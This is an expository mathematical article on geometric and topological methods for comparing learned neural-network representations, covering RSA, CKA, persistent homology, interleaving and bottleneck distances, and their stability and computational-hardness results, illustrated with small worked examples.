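# Topological and Geometric Tools for Comparing Learned Representations Across Models

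## How a representation becomes a shape that can be measured

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers, called a vector, at each layer. These numbers are the activations of the layer's units, or neurons. A representation is the set of activation vectors that a model, or one of its layers, produces for a set of inputs. Researchers compare representations to find out whether networks with different starting weights, designs or training data learn to arrange the same inputs in the same way.

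Geometric tools use the distances and angles between the vectors. Topological tools use features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as the number of separate pieces or holes, and record the scale at which each feature appears. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, sorted the topological work on neural networks into four areas and found the most papers in the one on activations.

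Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by what goes on inside it, compare two models to learn whether they encode the same structure, such as whether both separate animals from vehicles or arrange the months in a ring. They also want to know whether an explanation found in one model applies to the other, so that the work need not be redone for every new model. A similarity score bears on this second question only indirectly. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models can produce much the same outputs from dissimilar representations, and that a high score need not mean the models behave alike, because the score may leave out a difference that matters. It is safer to infer a difference in representations from a marked difference in outputs, since the representations must then differ at some layer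 unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the gap.

### Why the coordinates do not line up

Suppose a researcher shows the same 1,000 photographs to two networks and records each network's responses in a table, with one row per photograph and one column per neuron. The first table has 512 columns and the second has 768. The rows correspond across the two tables, but the columns do not.

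Even when two layers have the same width, their neurons may not correspond, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 17 to represent the same feature in two networks trained from different random starts. One set of vectors may also be a rotated copy of the other, so that a feature represented by a single neuron in one network is spread over several neurons in the other.

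Neuroscientists met this difficulty earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test computer models against recordings of brain activity. A direct comparison would have required deciding which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or small block of a brain scan. They compared distances instead. For each system, they measured how far apart its responses to each pair of inputs were and put the results in a table. The table has a row and a column for each input and none for the neurons, so two systems given the same inputs always produce tables of the same size. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "dissimilarity trick".

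Reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the whole set of vectors, or adding one fixed vector to all of them leaves every Euclidean (straight-line) distance unchanged. Uniform scaling multiplies all distances by the same factor, which is easy to divide out. Stretching the vectors along some directions and squeezing them along others changes the distances relative to one another, and researchers disagree about whether a comparison should count these changes. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer of the network can undo them with its weights and leave the output unchanged.

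*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) gives two arguments for preserving the distances between examples. The first is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map carries any such set of vectors onto any other. A score that ignores all such maps must therefore give every such set the same value, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The second is the empirical finding that networks from different random starts develop similar directions of large variance, which makes the distances between examples similar too. A score that ignores stretching misses this agreement. Most other tools in the field preserve distances.

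A point cloud is a finite set of vectors with a distance between each pair; here it has one vector for each input. When two clouds come from the same inputs, we know which points correspond. Paired comparisons use this correspondence, while unpaired comparisons ignore it. Unpaired methods apply more widely because they don't need common inputs, but Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, observe that they often discriminate less well because they discard the correspondence, which is already available when comparing network layers.

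A small example shows how the measures differ. Four inputs a, b, c and d lie on a line, at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6 in model A and 0, 3, 4 and 6 in model B. The following table gives the distances between them in model A.

| A | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Model B has this one.

| B | a | b | c | d |
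|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Only b has moved. It is beside a in model A and beside c in model B, so the three distances that involve b change and the other three stay the same.

### Two geometric baselines

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is the direct use of such tables. Its basic table is square and symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* sets out, so each pair of inputs needs only one entry. Write $w_{ij}$ for the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model, $w'_{ij}$ for the distance in the other, and $\bar w$ and $\bar w'$ for the averages over all pairs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

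$$\mathrm{RSA}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(w_{ij}-\bar w)(w'_{ij}-\bar w')}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(w_{ij}-\bar w)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(w'_{ij}-\bar w')^2}}$$

The correlation between two tables of distances runs from −1 to 1. Many users first replace each distance by its rank, which gives Spearman's correlation, so the score depends only on the order of the distances. To judge whether a score could have arisen by chance, users shuffle the input labels in one table many times and recompute the score each time.

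The transformations that leave an RSA score unchanged depend on the distance used in the table. With Euclidean distance, reordering the neurons, rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling do not change the score. Neuroscientists often instead use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, taken across neurons. This removes the overall level of activity in each response, but a rotation can change the score because it mixes the neurons and alters the average across them. RSA is therefore a family of scores, and two papers that report it may have measured different things.

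Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from dot products in place of distances. Let $X$ be the table of activations of one model, with a row for each input, and $Y$ that of the other, after subtracting from every column its mean. The products $K=XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L=YY^{\mathsf T}$ are then square tables whose entries measure how similar each two inputs are within a model. CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

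$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. This is the linear version of CKA. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice made little difference in most of their experiments. Reordering, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling don't change linear CKA, but uneven stretching can. Shifts don't change it either, because the means are subtracted.

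The two baselines are closely related. The squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ equals $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, so the table of dot products $K$ determines the table of distances. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) also cites a result that, under certain conditions, linear CKA amounts to RSA on a whitened table (one rescaled to remove correlations among its entries).

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on a task with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts, took each layer of one copy, and asked which layer of another copy was most similar to it. The right answer is the layer at the same depth, which linear CKA identified 99.3% of the time. Linear regression did so 45.4% of the time, and the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that looks for matching directions in two clouds of points,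 15.1%. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all the indexes did reasonably well, with little difference between them. The test shows that CKA can match corresponding layers across separately trained copies of a network, but not what those layers have in common.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can be written as a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each point cloud, weighted by the variance along each direction. A few directions of large variance therefore dominate. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on ten classes shared a subspace of about ten dimensions in their next-to-last layer. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, the plain estimate of CKA is biased, and Klabunde and colleagues relay the advice to use a corrected one.

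Both baselines combine all pairs of inputs into one number, and some differences in shape barely change it. For example, suppose one set has a thousand points evenly spaced around a circle, and a second has the same points squeezed slightly to leave a narrow gap. Their distance tables are almost the same, with a correlation close to 1. But joining neighbouring points closes the first set into a ring, while the second stays an open arc until the joining distance reaches the width of the gap.

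### From points to clusters, loops and voids

A finite set of points has no interesting topology of its own because the points are separate. To give it a shape, we have to join them into a simplicial complex. This is a collection of points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts, all called simplices. If a simplex is in the collection, so are all its faces; for example, a complex that contains a triangle also contains its three edges.

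The usual way to build one from a point cloud $P$ is to fix a distance $t$ and include every group of points that all lie within $t$ of one another:

$$\mathrm{VR}_t(P)=\{\sigma\subseteq P:\ \sigma\neq\emptyset,\ d(x,y)\le t\ \text{for all}\ x,y\in\sigma\}$$

An edge joins any two points within distance $t$ of each other, a filled triangle joins any three points that are all within $t$ of one another, and so on. No single $t$ is the right one, so $t$ increases from zero and the complexes at every value are kept. This growing family is the Vietoris-Rips filtration. It uses only the pairwise distances, so the two networks can have different widths, and any transformation that preserves distances leaves the filtration unchanged.

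Homology counts the holes in each complex by dimension. H0 counts the separate pieces, which for a point cloud are its clusters. H1 counts independent unfilled loops, like the one around the hole in a ring. H2 counts enclosed voids, like the inside of a balloon. The surfaces of a ball and a doughnut each have one piece and one void, but the ball's has no unfilled loops, while the doughnut's has two independent ones, one running the long way round and one passing through the hole.

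A cycle is a chain of edges that returns to its starting point. If a set of triangles in the complex has exactly that cycle as its boundary, the cycle encloses no hole. Two cycles that differ only by such a boundary go around the same hole and are counted once. Treating these cycles as equivalent gives a vector space whose dimension, the Betti number, is the number of holes. The same method counts voids, with closed surfaces in place of cycles and solid tetrahedra in place of triangles.

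Persistent homology follows each hole through the filtration. The value of $t$ at which a feature first appears is its birth, and the value at which it merges into an older feature or fills in is its death. Drawn as a line from birth to death, the feature becomes a bar, and the bars together make up the barcode. A persistence diagram holds the same list as points in a plane, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Every point lies above the diagonal where birth equals death, and the higher it lies above it, the longer the feature lasted. (A later section takes up how to measure the distance between two such diagrams.)

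The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 illustrate all of this. Of the six distances between them, four are sides of length 1 and two are diagonals of length √2, about 1.41.

| Scale | What enters | Separate pieces | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the four corners | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | the four sides | 1 | 1 |
| √2 | both diagonals, all triangles, the solid tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

We can add the four sides one at a time. The first three each join two separate pieces, which reduces the number of pieces from four to one. The fourth connects two points already in the same piece, so it closes a loop. At √2 the diagonals enter, along with the triangles that fill the loop. The four triangles alone would enclose a void, but the solid tetrahedron enters at the same scale, so H2 stays zero. The barcode has three H0 bars from 0 to 1, one H0 bar that never ends, and one H1 bar from 1 to √2.

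The lengths of the bars depend on geometry as well as topology. Stretching the square into a rectangle with sides 1 and 2 still gives one loop, but its bar now runs from 2 to √5, about 2.24. The bar has shrunk from 0.41 to 0.24, although the rectangle is larger.

### The spanning tree behind the clusters

One can read off the H0 barcode without any algebra. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) states that a cloud of $n$ points has $n$ bars in H0, all with birth at 0. One bar never ends, because the cloud eventually becomes a single piece. The other $n-1$ end at the lengths of the links in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the points.

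To see why, suppose we add all possible links in order from shortest to longest. A link between two clusters merges them and ends one H0 bar at the link's length, while a link within a cluster leaves H0 unchanged. The $n-1$ links that cause mergers connect all the points without forming a closed circuit, so they form a tree. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, note that selecting links this way is Kruskal's 1956 procedure for building a minimum spanning tree. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) spells out the exchange argument that shows the tree has the smallest total length. If a tree leaves out the shortest link between two groups of points, replacing a longer link between the same groups with the shortest one reduces the total length.

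On the square, any three of the four sides make a minimum spanning tree. Ties like this can change which links the tree contains, but not the list of their lengths. These lengths are also the heights at which clusters join in single-linkage clustering (*Persistence landscape velocity*, 2026). Death values can differ between papers by a factor of two, because some texts grow a ball around each point and measure scale by the radius, which puts every death at half the length of the link.

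The two models of the running example have these trees.

| Link | Length in A | Length in B |
|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 3 |
| b–c | 3 | 1 |
| c–d | 2 | 2 |

In model A, a joins b at scale 1, c joins d at 2, and the two pairs join at 3. In model B, b joins c at 1, d joins them at 2, and a joins last at 3. The groupings differ, but the deaths are 1, 2 and 3 in both models. Points on a line form no loops or voids, so the complete barcodes are identical and no unpaired comparison of them can distinguish A from B.

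The spanning trees also separate two things that models might share: which inputs they link, and how long the links are. You et al. examined both in vision and language models to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. Earlier work had corrected similarity scores for chance by shuffling which input goes with which. After the correction, the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared, while agreement about each input's nearest neighbours kept rising with capability, which suggested that models converge only in small neighbourhoods. You et al. suspected that this comparison had changed both the scale and the type of measure, since nearest-neighbour agreement counts shared local links and CKA depends on numerical similarities across all inputs. So they counted the spanning-tree links that two models share, which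 tests links across the whole cloud, and then repeated the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree counts with a penalty for each shared link whose length differs between the models.

At both scales, agreement on links survived the correction and generally grew with capability, but stricter penalties lowered agreement and flattened the trend. This suggests that an explanation is more likely to carry over between models if it depends on which inputs a model connects than if it depends on exact distances, though nobody in the study tested this. Shared links can also hide a difference in grouping. Models A and B have the same three links, so they look identical in a plain count of shared links, even though b belongs with a in one model and with c in the other.

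## The interleaving distance and the distances between persistence diagrams

Two trained networks rarely produce the same barcode, so comparing them requires a distance between barcodes. The interleaving distance is the smallest shift in scale at which the holes of each filtration map consistently into the other and back. The bottleneck distance pairs up the bars and takes the largest change in any birth or death. These distances are equal for filtrations with a single scale, such as Vietoris-Rips, so we can compute the distance by matching bars and interpret it as a shift in scale.

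### Persistence modules and interleavings

A barcode summarises a persistence module, which is a family of vector spaces connected by linear maps. At each scale $t$, homology gives a vector space $M_t$ whose dimension is the number of holes. As the scale grows from $s$ to $t$, a linear map $M_{s\to t}$ sends each hole to whatever it has become in the larger complex, or to zero if it has filled in. In H0, for example, $M_t$ has one basis vector for each cluster, and the map sends each cluster at scale $s$ to the cluster that contains it at scale $t$. The map $M_{t\to t}$ is the identity, and applying $M_{s\to t}$ and then $M_{t\to u}$ gives the same result as applying $M_{s\to u}$.

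Chazal, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues (2009), in *Proximity of Persistence Modules and their Diagrams*, introduced a way to compare two modules $M$ and $N$ even when they come from unrelated spaces. A δ-interleaving consists of two families of linear maps, one in each direction, that raise the scale by $\delta\ge 0$:

$$f_t: M_t\to N_{t+\delta},\qquad g_t: N_t\to M_{t+\delta}$$

These maps have to fit the modules' own. Moving up from $s$ to $t$ within $M$ and then crossing to $N$ must give the same result as crossing first and then moving up within $N$, and likewise in the other direction. A round trip must also give the same result as staying in one module while the scale rises by $2\delta$:

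$$g_{t+\delta}\circ f_t = M_{t\to t+2\delta},\qquad f_{t+\delta}\circ g_t = N_{t\to t+2\delta}$$

When $\delta=0$, these conditions make $M$ and $N$ isomorphic, meaning they are the same module up to a change of basis. A larger $\delta$ loosens the conditions, because a hole that lasts less than $2\delta$ has vanished by the end of the round trip, so the maps no longer have to preserve it. The interleaving distance $d_I(M,N)$ is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the values of $\delta$ for which such maps exist.

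Suppose $M$ has a single bar $[0,4)$, so its one hole appears at scale 0 and is gone at scale 4, and $N$ has a single bar $[1,5)$. With $\delta=1$, $f$ sends the hole of $M$ at scale $t$ to the hole of $N$ at scale $t+1$, which exists whenever $M$ has a hole at scale $t$. In the other direction, $g$ sends the hole of $N$ at scale $t$ to the hole of $M$ at scale $t+1$ for $1 \le t < 3$. From $t=3$ on, $g$ is zero because $M$ has no hole at scale $t+1$. A round trip from $M$ therefore takes the hole at scale $t$ to the same hole at scale $t+2$ if $t$ is below 2, and gives zero otherwise. The map within $M$ from scale $t$ to scale $t+2$ does the same. The round trip from $N$ likewise matches the map within $N$, so the two modules are 1-interleaved.

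A shift smaller than 1 does not work. With $\delta=0.9$, $f$ sends the hole of $M$ at scale 0 to scale 0.9 in $N$, where there are no holes, so its image is zero. The hole at later scales is the same one carried forward, so $f$ must send it to zero there too. Every round trip from $M$ is then zero. But a round trip must agree with carrying the hole forward by 1.8 units within $M$, which is not zero at scale 0 because the hole lasts for 4 units. The distance between the two bars is therefore 1.

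The bars [0,1) and [5,6) are much further apart on the scale, yet their interleaving distance is 0.5. With $\delta=0.5$, every $f_t$ and $g_t$ can be zero. A round trip raises the scale by 1 and neither hole lasts that long, so zero is the correct result. With a smaller $\delta$, some round trips would have to preserve a hole, but no shift that small can carry the first bar to the second. *The Theory of the Interleaving Distance on Multidimensional Persistence Modules* (Lesnick, 2011) gives the general rule that the distance between a single bar and the module with no holes is half the bar's length. Short bars therefore contribute little to the distance, wherever they occur.

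### Matching the points of two diagrams

The bottleneck distance works on the diagrams directly. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, add to each diagram every point of the diagonal, repeated as often as necessary, and then consider all one-to-one matchings $\gamma$ between the two diagrams $D$ and $D'$:

$$d_B(D,D')=\inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{x\in D}\ \lVert x-\gamma(x)\rVert_\infty$$

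Here $\lVert x-\gamma(x)\rVert_\infty$ is the change in birth or the change in death, whichever is larger. The bottleneck distance is the largest distance any point moves, minimised over all matchings. A point on the diagonal is a feature that dies as soon as it is born, so matching a bar to the diagonal amounts to deleting it, and the two diagrams don't need the same number of points. The shortest such move shifts birth and death towards each other until they meet, so each moves by half the bar's length. A bar that never ends can only match another such bar. In H0 both start at 0, so the distance between them is 0.

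Matching [0,4) to [1,5) moves each endpoint by 1, while sending both intervals to the diagonal moves each endpoint by 2. Matching [0,1) to [5,6) moves each endpoint by 5, while sending both to the diagonal moves each by 0.5. The smaller value in each case equals the interleaving distance.

Since only the worst move counts, the bottleneck distance does not reflect how many other points have moved. The Wasserstein distance adds up all the moves, raised to a power $p\ge 1$ that the user chooses:

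$$W_p(D,D')=\Bigl(\inf_{\gamma}\ \sum_{x\in D}\lVert x-\gamma(x)\rVert^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Papers differ in how they measure how far each point moves. With the same measure as above, the Wasserstein distance is at least as large as the bottleneck distance and approaches it as $p$ grows.

The bottleneck distance and $W_1$ can rank the same changes in opposite order. Suppose a diagram has 100 bars from 0 to 2. Lengthening one of them by 0.5 gives a bottleneck distance of 0.5 and a $W_1$ of 0.5. Lengthening all of them by 0.1 gives a bottleneck distance of 0.1 and a $W_1$ of 10. The bottleneck distance is the more natural choice for checking whether one prominent loop is present in both models, but it can miss most of the change when all the clusters tighten during training.

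### Why the two distances agree

The isometry theorem is the general result behind the matching numbers in the examples:

$$d_I(M,N)=d_B(M,N)$$

It holds for one-parameter modules whose vector spaces all have finite dimension, including every module that comes from a finite point cloud. Such a module splits into its bars, meaning one can choose bases so that each bar evolves independently of the others.

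This splitting makes one half of the proof easy. If a matching moves no point by more than $\delta$, we can interleave each matched pair of bars in the same way as $[0,4)$ and $[1,5)$, and use zero maps for the bars matched to the diagonal. Together these maps form a $\delta$-interleaving of the two modules.

The other half is harder because the interleaving map $f$ may send one bar of $M$ to a combination of several bars of $N$, so it is unclear which bars to match. Chazal, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues first proved that the diagrams of two δ-interleaved modules lie within 3δ of each other. They then constructed a continuous path of modules between the two and used it to reduce the bound to δ, which is the best possible.

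The theorem matters in practice because an interleaving involves linear maps at every real number $t$, with no obvious way to search for the best ones, whereas the bottleneck distance can be found by a finite search. Its value must be the difference between two births, the difference between two deaths, or half the length of a bar. To test a candidate value $\delta$, a program links each point of one diagram to the points of the other that lie within $\delta$ of it, then checks whether some matching along these links covers all the bars longer than $2\delta$. Repeating the test on a sorted list of candidates finds the smallest one that works. *Computing the interleaving distance is NP-hard* (Bjerkevik, Botnan and Kerber, 2018) gives the time for the matching as $O(n^{1.5}\log n)$ for diagrams with $n$ points, so diagrams with thousands of bars are manageable.

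### Stability

A distance between diagrams would be of little use if a tiny change in the activations could produce a completely different diagram. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues ruled this out in a setting that does not involve point clouds. Take a continuous function $f$ on some space, such as the height of the ground across a map, and let a water level $t$ rise. The flooded region $\{f\le t\}$ grows with $t$, so it has a persistence diagram $D(f)$ that records when pools appear and merge. Under mild conditions on the functions,

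$$d_B(D(f),D(g))\le \max_x |f(x)-g(x)|$$

If two height maps differ by at most one metre everywhere, one persistence diagram can be turned into the other without moving any point by more than one metre. But both functions have to be defined on the same space, so this result does not apply to two unrelated point clouds. Chazal, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues removed this restriction by working with the persistence modules alone.

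To state the corresponding result for clouds, we need a measure of how different two clouds $X$ and $Y$ are. A correspondence $C$ is a set of pairs $(x,y)$ in which every point of $X$ and every point of $Y$ appears at least once, and a point may appear in several pairs. Its distortion is the largest change in distance that it causes:

$$\mathrm{dis}(C)=\max_{(x,y),(x',y')\in C}\bigl|d_X(x,x')-d_Y(y,y')\bigr|$$

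The Gromov-Hausdorff distance $d_{GH}(X,Y)$ is half the smallest distortion that any correspondence achieves. It is zero exactly when the two clouds are isometric, that is, when some one-to-one pairing of their points preserves all distances. The stability theorem for Vietoris-Rips diagrams is then

$$d_B\bigl(\mathrm{dgm}(X),\mathrm{dgm}(Y)\bigr)\le 2\,d_{GH}(X,Y)$$

and it holds for clusters, loops and voids alike.

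*Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) gives a short proof. Take a correspondence with distortion $\varepsilon$. Points of $X$ that form a simplex at scale $t$ lie within $t$ of one another. Their partners in $Y$ then lie within $t+\varepsilon$ of one another, so they form a simplex at scale $t+\varepsilon$. The same is true from $Y$ to $X$, so the correspondence gives maps in both directions that raise the scale by $\varepsilon$. These maps induce an $\varepsilon$-interleaving of the homology. Since the smallest $\varepsilon$ is $2d_{GH}$, the interleaving distance is at most $2d_{GH}$. The proof does not use the triangle inequality, so it also covers the correlation-based tables of representational similarity analysis, which can violate it. The factor of 2 disappears if one measures scale by the radius, as Lesnick does.

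The square with sides of length 1 and a rectangle with sides 1 and 1.2 show that the bound can be exact.

| | Square | Rectangle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in H0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Birth of the loop | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Death of the loop | 1.414 | 1.562 | 0.148 |

Matching the two loops to each other gives a distance of 0.2, the larger of the changes in birth and death. Sending both to the diagonal gives 0.207, half the length of the square's loop (0.414), so the bottleneck distance in H1 is 0.2. Pairing each corner of the square with the matching corner of the rectangle changes two sides by 0.2 and the diagonals by 0.148. The distortion is therefore 0.2, and the Gromov-Hausdorff distance is at most 0.1. It is also at least 0.1, because by the stability theorem a smaller value would imply a bottleneck distance below 0.2. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is therefore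 0.1, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Finding the Gromov-Hausdorff distance directly would require a search over all correspondences, but by the theorem, the diagrams give a lower bound on it. If two models see the same inputs and their diagrams are 0.2 apart, then at least one pair of inputs must differ in distance by 0.2 or more between the models. This holds even though the diagrams don't record which point is which, because the theorem covers every correspondence, including the true pairing of the inputs. The point clouds have to be on a common scale first, for example after dividing each one's distances by their mean. Otherwise, doubling all of a network's activations would double the length of every bar, and the diagram distance would mostly measure the difference in scale.

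The Wasserstein distance has no equally simple guarantee. If every pairwise distance changes by at most $\varepsilon$, each of the $n-1$ finite bars in H0 can change by up to $\varepsilon$. These changes can add up to $(n-1)\varepsilon$, so the bound worsens as the number of inputs grows.

The stability theorem bounds the effect of small changes in the distances, but not the effect of adding a few badly placed points. For example, adding the centre of the unit square to its four corners removes the loop. The centre is only 0.707 from each corner, so as soon as the sides enter at scale 1, the triangles that meet at the centre fill the square. This is consistent with the theorem because the new point is not close to any existing one. Noise spread over many dimensions can also make the bound too large to be informative. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) studies a related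 difficulty.

### What a distance of zero leaves open

By the inequality, similar clouds have similar diagrams, but similar diagrams can come from quite different clouds. Models A and B of the running example have identical barcodes, so the bottleneck distance between them is 0. The clouds are not isometric, however, because two inputs are 5 apart in model A and no two inputs are 5 apart in model B.

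For points on a line, the barcode depends only on the sizes of the gaps between neighbours, not on their order. The gaps are 1, 3, 2 in model A and 3, 1, 2 in model B, so the two barcodes are the same. For a thousand points with 999 gaps of different sizes, the gaps could appear in 999! orders, or half as many if we treat mirror images as the same, and all of them would have the same barcode.

The Gromov-Hausdorff distance does separate A from B. The best correspondence pairs both a and b of model A with a of model B, pairs c of model A with both b and c of model B, and pairs d with d. No distance changes by more than 1. Since all the distances are whole numbers and the clouds are not isometric, every correspondence changes some distance by at least 1. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is half the smallest achievable maximum change, so it is 0.5. The stability theorem then guarantees only that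 the diagrams are at most 1 apart, which is not informative here.

The best correspondence pairs b in one model with a in the other and has distortion 1. Pairing each input with itself gives distortion 2. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is therefore also an unpaired comparison. Suppose one network has a cluster of cats and a cluster of trucks, and another has the same point cloud with the cats and trucks swapped one for one. The distance between the two clouds is zero, even though the inputs are in different places.

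Replacing the bottleneck distance with a more refined distance between modules would not distinguish A from B. Lesnick proved that when two modules have finite descriptions, as those of finite clouds do, their interleaving distance is zero only if they are isomorphic. The modules of A and B are therefore isomorphic. Computing homology has already removed the difference between the clouds, so no distance that takes only the modules as input can recover it.

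### The most sensitive stable distance

Stability alone is a weak requirement. A distance that assigns zero to every pair of modules is perfectly stable, but it is useless. Lesnick therefore asked which stable distance is the most sensitive. He counts a distance $d$ as stable if, for any two functions on the same space, the distance between their homology modules never exceeds the largest difference between the functions. The interleaving distance is stable in this sense, and every other stable distance satisfies

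$$d(M,N)\le d_I(M,N)$$

This property is called universality. The main step in Lesnick's proof is to build, from two $\varepsilon$-interleaved modules, one space with two functions on it that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and whose homology modules are the given ones. Any stable distance must then put the two modules within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Since this holds for every interleaving, no stable distance can exceed $d_I$.

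The construction requires vector spaces over a prime field, meaning the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. This includes the integers modulo 2, which Cohen-Steiner and colleagues used. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022) lists the extension to all fields as an open question, although Lesnick proved a version for one-parameter modules that holds over any field.

For diagrams with a single scale parameter, universality supports using the bottleneck distance, which equals $d_I$. It also explains why the Wasserstein distance has a weaker guarantee. A Wasserstein distance can be larger than the bottleneck distance between the same two diagrams, so it can't be stable in Lesnick's sense. Users who choose a Wasserstein distance gain sensitivity to many small changes but lose a bound that doesn't depend on the number of points.

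### More than one parameter

The loop that disappears when we add the centre of the square illustrates a general weakness of Vietoris-Rips homology. Lesnick notes that it is very sensitive to adding or removing outliers and barely responds to how densely the points lie. One remedy is to let two parameters vary. We give every point a score that is low in dense regions and high for outliers. For each pair of values $(a,b)$, we keep only the points with a score of at most $a$ and join those within distance $b$ of one another. A loop of densely packed points can then appear at low values of $a$, where the outliers that would fill it are excluded.

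The resulting module has a vector space for every pair $(a,b)$, and a map between two of these spaces whenever neither parameter decreases. Interleavings are defined as before, except that both parameters rise by $\delta$. There is no fully satisfactory barcode, because modules with two parameters break up into pieces far more varied than bars, so the isometry theorem no longer provides a shortcut to the interleaving distance. Even when all the pieces are of a simple kind called intervals, matching them can give a number arbitrarily far from the interleaving distance.

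For several years nobody knew how hard it was to compute the interleaving distance. *Computational Complexity of the Interleaving Distance* (2017) showed that it is at least as hard as the following matrix problem. Given two square matrices $A$ and $B$ in which certain entries must be zero, find values for the remaining entries that make $AB$ the identity matrix. Each entry of $A$ represents a possible map from a piece of one module to a piece of the other. The forced zeros mark pairs of pieces with no map between them, and the equation expresses the round-trip condition. Some cases clearly have no solution. For example, if the first row of $A$ can be non-zero only in its second entry, and the first column of $B$ only in its first, then the top left entry of $AB$ is always 0, whereas the identity matrix has a 1 there.

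The 2017 paper conjectured that the puzzle is NP-hard in general, and Bjerkevik and colleagues proved it by encoding logical formulas as matrices. Computing the interleaving distance is therefore NP-hard with just two parameters, even for modules made of intervals. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of other problems that have no known efficient method, including many in scheduling and logic. Approximating the distance to within any factor smaller than 3 is NP-hard too. In Bjerkevik and colleagues' construction, the two modules are 1-interleaved if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise their distance is 3, so a method with that guarantee could distinguish the two cases and solve the puzzle.

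These results concern the worst case, and the interleaving distance can be easier to approximate for special classes of modules. For example, when both modules are made of rectangles in the plane of the two parameters, matching the rectangles approximates the distance to within a factor of 3 in polynomial time.

### Merge trees, Reeb graphs and Mapper graphs

Interleaving graphs instead of vector spaces is another way to keep more information. A merge tree has a leaf where each cluster is born and a branching point where two clusters join, at a height equal to the scale at which they join. A $\delta$-interleaving of two merge trees sends each point of either tree to a point of the other that lies $\delta$ higher, and a round trip must lead to the same point as climbing $2\delta$ within the starting tree. In *Interleaving Distance between Merge Trees*, Morozov, Beketayev and Weber proved that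 the interleaving distance is stable and never smaller than the bottleneck distance between the corresponding diagrams.

For models A and B, whose inputs merge in different groupings, the interleaving distance between the trees is 0.5, although the distance between the diagrams is 0. The correspondence that achieved the Gromov-Hausdorff distance also gives a 0.5-interleaving of the trees. A smaller $\delta$ would not work. A round trip between the trees would end before any clusters had merged, so the maps would have to pair the four leaves one to one. The leaves a and b, which merge at scale 1 in A, would have to map to b and c, the only two that merge early enough in B. Then c and d would have to map to a and d. But c and d merge at 2 in A, while a and d do not merge until 3 in B, more than $\delta$ later.

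The difference arises because a map of trees must send clusters to clusters, whereas a linear map can send a cluster to a sum of clusters. With arithmetic modulo 2, one isomorphism between the H0 modules of A and B sends a to a, b to a + b + c, c to b, and d to d. All the merging scales then agree, but the sum a + b + c corresponds to no input or cluster. An interleaving of modules therefore need not give a way to translate one model's inputs into another's.

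Reeb graphs extend this idea from trees to graphs with loops. To build one from a function on a space, one takes the points at each value of the function and shrinks each connected piece of them to a single point. An upright ring, with height as the function, gives a loop, because each height between the bottom and the top meets the ring in two separate places. To interleave two Reeb graphs, one smooths each by $\delta$, which blurs together nearby values of the function and shortens loops from both ends. The maps go from each graph into the smoothed version of the other.

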